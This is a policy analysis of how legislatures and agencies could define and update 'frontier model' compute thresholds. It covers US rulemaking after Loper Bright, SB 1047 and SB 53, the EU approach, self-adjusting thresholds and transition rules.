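The panel will need reliable figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including how much compute they use. Without that capacity, officials would base a new threshold on the same incomplete estimates that researchers already struggle with.

California's department has a deadline but cannot change the definition itself. The Commission can change its definition, but no law says when it must decide whether to do so. A law could easily give an agency both the power and a deadline by requiring it to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if it decides to change nothing.

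### When an American agency fills in the details

In the United States, Congress often writes a general definition and leaves an agency to write a more detailed one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency usually has more technical expertise than a legislature and can update its rules more easily. But agency officials are not elected, and a company can challenge a regulation on grounds that would not work against a statute.

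Agencies can be slow too. They normally have to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The steps up to the final rule can take from several months to several years, and a White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall about fivefold during an 18-month rulemaking. Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip exports to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline.

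The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) made the legal basis for such rules more important. Under the doctrine from *Chevron* (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term only loosely. In 2010 the department said it covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a judge would compare the two readings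 and pick one, and could decide either way on whether the statute covers a 2-horsepower motor.

An agency that had to interpret "frontier model" would be in the same position. Suppose Congress copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which also covered models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If an agency then announced that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would meet that test in 2027, a developer could argue that Congress never gave the agency the power to set that figure.

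Congress can avoid this by expressly directing the agency to define the term and keep the definition up to date. A court would then mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within its instructions, instead of choosing its own meaning for "frontier". Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations* argues that her warning is somewhat overstated, because the decision leaves express grants of authority like these intact. The decision concerns federal agencies, so it does not control how California's courts treat state agencies.

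How the grant is worded matters almost as much as whether there is one. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds from 2027, with the old ones staying in force until it acted. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, or switched to a capability test if compute stopped being informative. By contrast, a grant to define "frontier model" however the agency likes might exceed constitutional limits. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving away legislative power only twice, both times in 1935, but some justices want a stricter test. The Court also expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions of great economic or political importance. A safer grant would state the harm the law is meant to prevent, list the kinds of evidence the agency may use, and let it choose the measure.

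Maldonado would have Congress assign this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models. The center would consult companies in developing a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and would create a process for updating it regularly. Maldonado hopes this would also keep legal definitions from diverging.

Such a definition would still work as training gets cheaper, but the centre would have to rely partly on companies that have an interest in the result. The centre belongs to an agency that mostly writes voluntary standards, so its definition would bind nobody without a statute. If there were a statute, California's department would have to recommend following the federal definition where it suited SB 53's purposes, but the state's legislature could refuse.

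### Lines that move by themselves

A law can also try to avoid the need for updates by using a threshold that adjusts itself. The EU's underlying test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so it rises automatically as they improve. A similar test based on training compute might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. But if another company had secretly used 3 × 10^27, the true threshold would be 3 × 10^26, and a developer whose model fell between the two thresholds could not know that it was exempt. An official would have to collect companies' compute totals and publish the threshold, which would make it somewhat less automatic.

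The May 2024 version of SB 1047 included a performance test tied to the models of 2024. As training became more efficient, models trained with less compute would have met that test, so the compute threshold would in effect have fallen.

A legislature could instead write a schedule into the law, such as dividing the threshold by three every year. Everyone could plan around it, but any error in the assumed rate would compound. After three years, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24. The right figure would be about 1.7 × 10^25 if methods had improved at the slowest of the estimated rates, and about 6.7 × 10^23 if they had improved at the fastest.

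*Legal Considerations* describes another definition that changes over time, this one based on what regulators already know. American law on toxic substances treats a chemical as "new" if it is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency, and new chemicals face extra scrutiny before anyone may manufacture them. A similar law for AI would drop models from the frontier category once officials understood their abilities and risks. This fits the everyday sense of "frontier" unusually well. However, someone would have to decide when officials understand a model well enough, and a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

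### How much change developers can live with

Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, and a threshold that changes partway through can impose duties they did not budget for. Mario Mariniello, also of Bruegel, told the Taiwanese reporters that uncertainty, including about compliance standards, is far worse for companies than regulation itself. Frequent updates also give lobbyists more chances to influence the definition. An agency that can lower a threshold to catch a dangerous model can usually also raise it to please an industry, and a new government may want it to do so.

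Leaving definitions unchanged also keeps them consistent across states. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and since New York's amendments of March 2026 they have defined a frontier model in nearly the same words. If California alone lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered there but not in the other two states. A company could handle that difference fairly easily by applying the lowest threshold everywhere. Compliance would be harder if one state adopted a capability test while the others kept counting operations.

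The argument for flexibility is that the facts will change even if the law does not, and a predictable threshold does the public little good if it covers the wrong models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds, predicts that better training methods will soon make any fixed threshold outdated and recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. Governments have managed frequent revisions before, when presidents changed the supercomputer limits seven times in about nine years.

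GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. But most of that evidence will concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know about the models just below it.

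Transition rules can make each change less disruptive. A law could fix the date of the yearly decision and apply a new threshold only to training runs that begin at least six months later. Developers could then finish earlier runs under the rules they had planned for. Models from those runs would stay outside the law, however capable they turned out to be, unless a regulator could also designate them individually.
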